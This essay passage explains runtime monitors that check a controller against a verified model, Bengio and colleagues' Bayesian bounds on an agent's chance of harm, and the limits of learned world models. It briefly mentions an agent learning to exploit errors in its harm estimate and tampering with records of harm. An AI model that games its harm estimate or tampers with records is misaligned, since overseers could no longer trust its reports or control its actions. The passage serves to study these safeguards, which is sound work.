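If the tank held 6 litres and the controller added 1 litre per second for one second, the tank should now hold 7 litres. A reading of 7.5 means that water is also coming from somewhere else, perhaps a garden hose. Whatever the source, the monitor's check fails and the fallback drains the tank.

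The theorem prover derives the test from the model, along with a proof that passing it is enough for the safety result to apply. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study of a safety model for self-driving cars, describes how the hard reasoning happens in advance and leaves a formula in plain arithmetic, so the running system only has to insert its measurements. The monitor also checks the controller's choices, so according to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), it can safeguard an unverified controller, such as a neural network.

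The guarantee holds only if there is a limit to how far the real system can depart from the model before the monitor's next reading, because the monitor detects a departure only after it has happened. If the hose can add at most half a litre per second and the controller acts every second, half a litre of spare room is enough, but no amount of room would be enough if the flow had no limit. Mitsch and Platzer write that safety guarantees are impossible if the real system might be infinitely far from the model. Without a limit, their monitors still detect departures at each reading, but the fallback is only a best effort.

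Sensors are also never exact, so an equation that required exact agreement would constantly fail. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose state sensors can only partly measure.

Some of the email agent's assumptions could be monitored this way. Before each message is sent, a monitor could look up the address in the mail directory and block the message if the address is a list with an outside member. This check happens before any harm, so it needs no safety margin. The assumption that employees verify bank details is much harder to monitor. The first evidence against it may be missing money, and no fallback can unsend the email at that point.

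### A bound without knowing the true theory

Monitoring requires a model to start from. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask what a system can guarantee when it has many candidate models, or *theories*, and doesn't know which is true. They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right. A majority vote could overrule that person. If the committee instead follows whichever member predicts the most harm, it will never underestimate the danger, but it may never do anything.

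Their compromise weights each theory by its *posterior*, which is its probability in the light of the data so far. Suppose an agent proposes an action, and three theories remain:

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of harm according to the theory | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1% | 0.006 |
| B | 0.3 | 5% | 0.015 |
| C | 0.1 | 40% | 0.040 |

The average chance of harm is the sum of the products, 6.1%. If C is true, this is a serious underestimate. One of the paper's rules is to pick the theory with the largest product, here C, and use its figure of 40%. Bengio and colleagues prove that once there is enough data, the true chance of harm is no higher than the figure this rule gives. The proof requires independent observations from a fixed distribution, and the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

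Observations of an office are not like that, since staff change their habits as they get used to the agent. A second result drops the requirement. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it. If

α < δ × (the prior probability of the true theory)

then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action, the true chance of harm is no higher than the largest figure among the theories kept. The *prior* is the probability a theory had before any data.

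With α = 0.2, the rule keeps A and B but drops C, because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1. The bound on harm then falls from 40% to 5%. But if each theory had a prior of one third, α = 0.2 requires δ to be above 0.6, so the guaranteed probability that the bound holds is less than 40%. For 90% confidence, α has to be below 0.033. The rule then keeps C, and the bound goes back up to 40%.

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules in a simple game. An agent chooses among ten slot machines, whose average payouts depend on a hidden code with 1,024 possible values. A machine explodes and ends the game if it pays out too much, so the agent's reward conflicts with its safety. They ran 10,000 games for each setting. With low values of α, the agent rejected almost every action, so it rarely caused an explosion but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and often caused an explosion. Values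 in between did about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

Even with a guardrail that used the true code, the agent often died when actions with up to a 10% chance of an explosion were allowed. A game could last 25 rounds, and taking a 10% risk in every round gives a 93% chance of dying. The bounds apply to one decision at a time, so a company would have to set its limit for each email low enough to keep the total risk over a year acceptable.

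The hardest condition to meet is that the list must include the true theory, with a prior above zero. This is easy in a game with 1,024 codes. But an office has as many exceptions as the telephone call in the qualification problem, and probably no theory that anyone writes down is exactly true of it. The paper lists other open problems, including how to compute the posteriors at all and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the estimate of harm.

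As long as the records of harm are accurate, no amount of data can distinguish a theory that predicts when harm occurs from one that predicts when somebody records it. If α is low enough, the rule will probably keep both theories, so the system can avoid tampering with the records, provided that the true theory counts tampering as a harm. This matters for the email agent because a fraud that nobody notices looks just like an honest payment.

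### Learned world models in 2026

Much recent work trains a network to predict what will happen after each action, instead of relying on handwritten theories. Such models are now good enough to train robots and plan their movements. But *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that safety cannot be inferred from predictive accuracy alone. Errors accumulate when a model predicts a long sequence of events, and planning tends to favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically.

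The second problem makes the estimate of ε unreliable. Suppose a model is wrong about one action in 1,000, and in each such case it predicts a large profit from something harmful. An agent that chose at random would pick one of these actions about once in 1,000 choices. An agent that compares 10,000 actions and takes the most profitable will have about ten of them to choose from, and will very likely pick one. An estimate of ε based on ordinary behaviour would therefore be too low by a factor of hundreds.

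Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes a warehouse delivery robot that trains mostly in the main corridor, then finds a shortcut with a high expected reward. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never encountered the forklifts there. Researchers can already estimate how far a learned model departs from its environment, but Delgrange describes current estimates as conservative and often static, since they assume that the data keep the same distribution or that the agent has explored everything. The paper proposes estimates that change as the robot learns, and the verifier would mark routes like the shortcut as uncertified. The paper is a research agenda and reports no measured errors.

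Dalrymple and colleagues have a more hopeful argument, which also answers Dickson's doubts about complexity and data. An AI system that could carry out a complicated and dangerous plan reliably must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) gives this some mathematical support. It proves that if an agent is good enough at certain test goals, anyone can work out from its choices an approximate probability for a particular event, such as a door opening when the agent pushes it. The error has an upper bound, which includes the term

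1/(2(n + 1))

where n grows with the length of the test goals. With n = 100 this term is about 0.005. Getting it down to one in a million would take an n of about 500,000.

The result also covers only the events on which the agent has passed the tests. That limits the hopeful argument, because a verifier needs a model that is accurate for any course of action the agent might take, while a dangerous agent needs to predict well only what follows from the one it has chosen.

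Older engineering methods can provide better accuracy guarantees in narrow settings. *Reduced-Order Models* (2026) compares learned world models with the simplified physical models engineers have long used, for example to control temperatures in a building full of equipment. The older models can come with an error bound calculated in advance and a defined range of conditions in which it holds. Researchers usually judge learned models by how well they predict or how well an agent performs with them. A recent formal guarantee for a learned model covers the structure of its internal representation but doesn't limit the error in any particular prediction.

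Learned models have made more measurable progress as alarms. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robots' behaviour, describes a small world model with 570,000 parameters that flags likely failures when its uncertainty rises. It learns without examples of failure. In tests that included recordings of a real two-armed robot handling cables, its failure-detection rate was 3.8 percentage points higher than that of the next-best learned method. The alarm resembles a ModelPlex monitor, but there is no proof that the robot is safe when the alarm is silent.
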